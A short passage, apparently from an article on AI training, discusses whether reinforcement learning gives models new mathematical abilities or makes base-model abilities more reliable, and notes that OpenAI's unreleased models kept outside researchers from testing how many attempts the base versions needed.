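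None of these results settles whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes the base model's existing ones more reliable. OpenAI had not released the models behind its proofs, so outside researchers could not test how many attempts the base versions needed to solve the same problems. If a base version could solve them within a few hundred attempts, the ability would have come mostly from pretraining, but if it needed trillions, it could have solved them only in theory, and the later training would have made solving them practical.
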